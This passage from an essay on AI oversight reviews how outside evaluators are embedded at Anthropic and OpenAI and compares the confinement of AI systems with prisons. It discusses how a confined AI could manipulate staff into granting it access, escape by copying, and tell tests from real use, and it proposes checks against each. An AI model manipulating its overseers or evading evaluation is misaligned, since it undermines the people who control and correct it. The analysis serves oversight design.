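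Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people have company equipment and desks and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

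The first results were mixed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative so that competitors would not see it. This motive is reasonable, though readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. Readers had much less to go on at Ashworth, where managers suppressed critical reports outright.

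OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

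OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are stricter than Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety group, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

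A prison inspector under these rules could speak freely only to officers the governor had approved, and would need his confirmation to quote them. She would have learned little at Ashworth, because managers would not have put forward the people who knew or had kept the useful information. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research may also tell the public when the company refuses to confirm something, which makes refusing more awkward for the company.

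The other difficulty is independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. A government could give evaluators authority that the company can't revoke, but it would find the social ties harder to remove, because people who know enough to inspect an AI company will often know the people who work there.

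The subjects announced for these assessments don't include whether a model has influenced the staff around it. An evaluator could check this with fairly little work. She could choose 20 recent decisions to give a system more access, read the conversations that came before each, and see whether an employee or the AI first suggested it. She could then ask the employee who else had agreed. The case for doing this, like the case for the checks for a conditioned prison unit, rests only on reasoning.

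### Where the comparison with prisons fails

A confined AI can't offer sex or cash, which removes the motive of most predatory officers and of those who smuggle for money. It can still offer finished work, praise, company and results that make a researcher's career. Staff can be manipulated without money, as the Texas employees who fell in love with inmates were.

An AI can also talk to many employees at once. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would give in to a certain request. A prisoner who meets 24 officers in a year has about a 2% chance of meeting one who would (1 − 0.999²⁴). An AI that talks to 2,000 employees has an 86% chance. But if only 10 of them can grant the request, the chance of success falls to about 1%, so limiting who holds permissions may matter more than limiting who talks to the AI.

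Copying makes an escape harder to undo, but it also lets the guards run a test that no prison can. They can put the same request to 100 copies of the AI, with an actor in the engineer's place, and see how often it asks for access it doesn't need. This works less well if the AI can tell the test from a real conversation.

The company can also log every word, whereas investigators in Baltimore needed wiretaps. But someone has to read the logs, and federal prisons often failed to check the calls they recorded. Pausing is simpler, because an AI's request for a new permission can nearly always wait until tomorrow, unlike a prisoner's need for a doctor. An engineer who feels pressed to agree can close the conversation and leave the decision to a colleague who hasn't read it.
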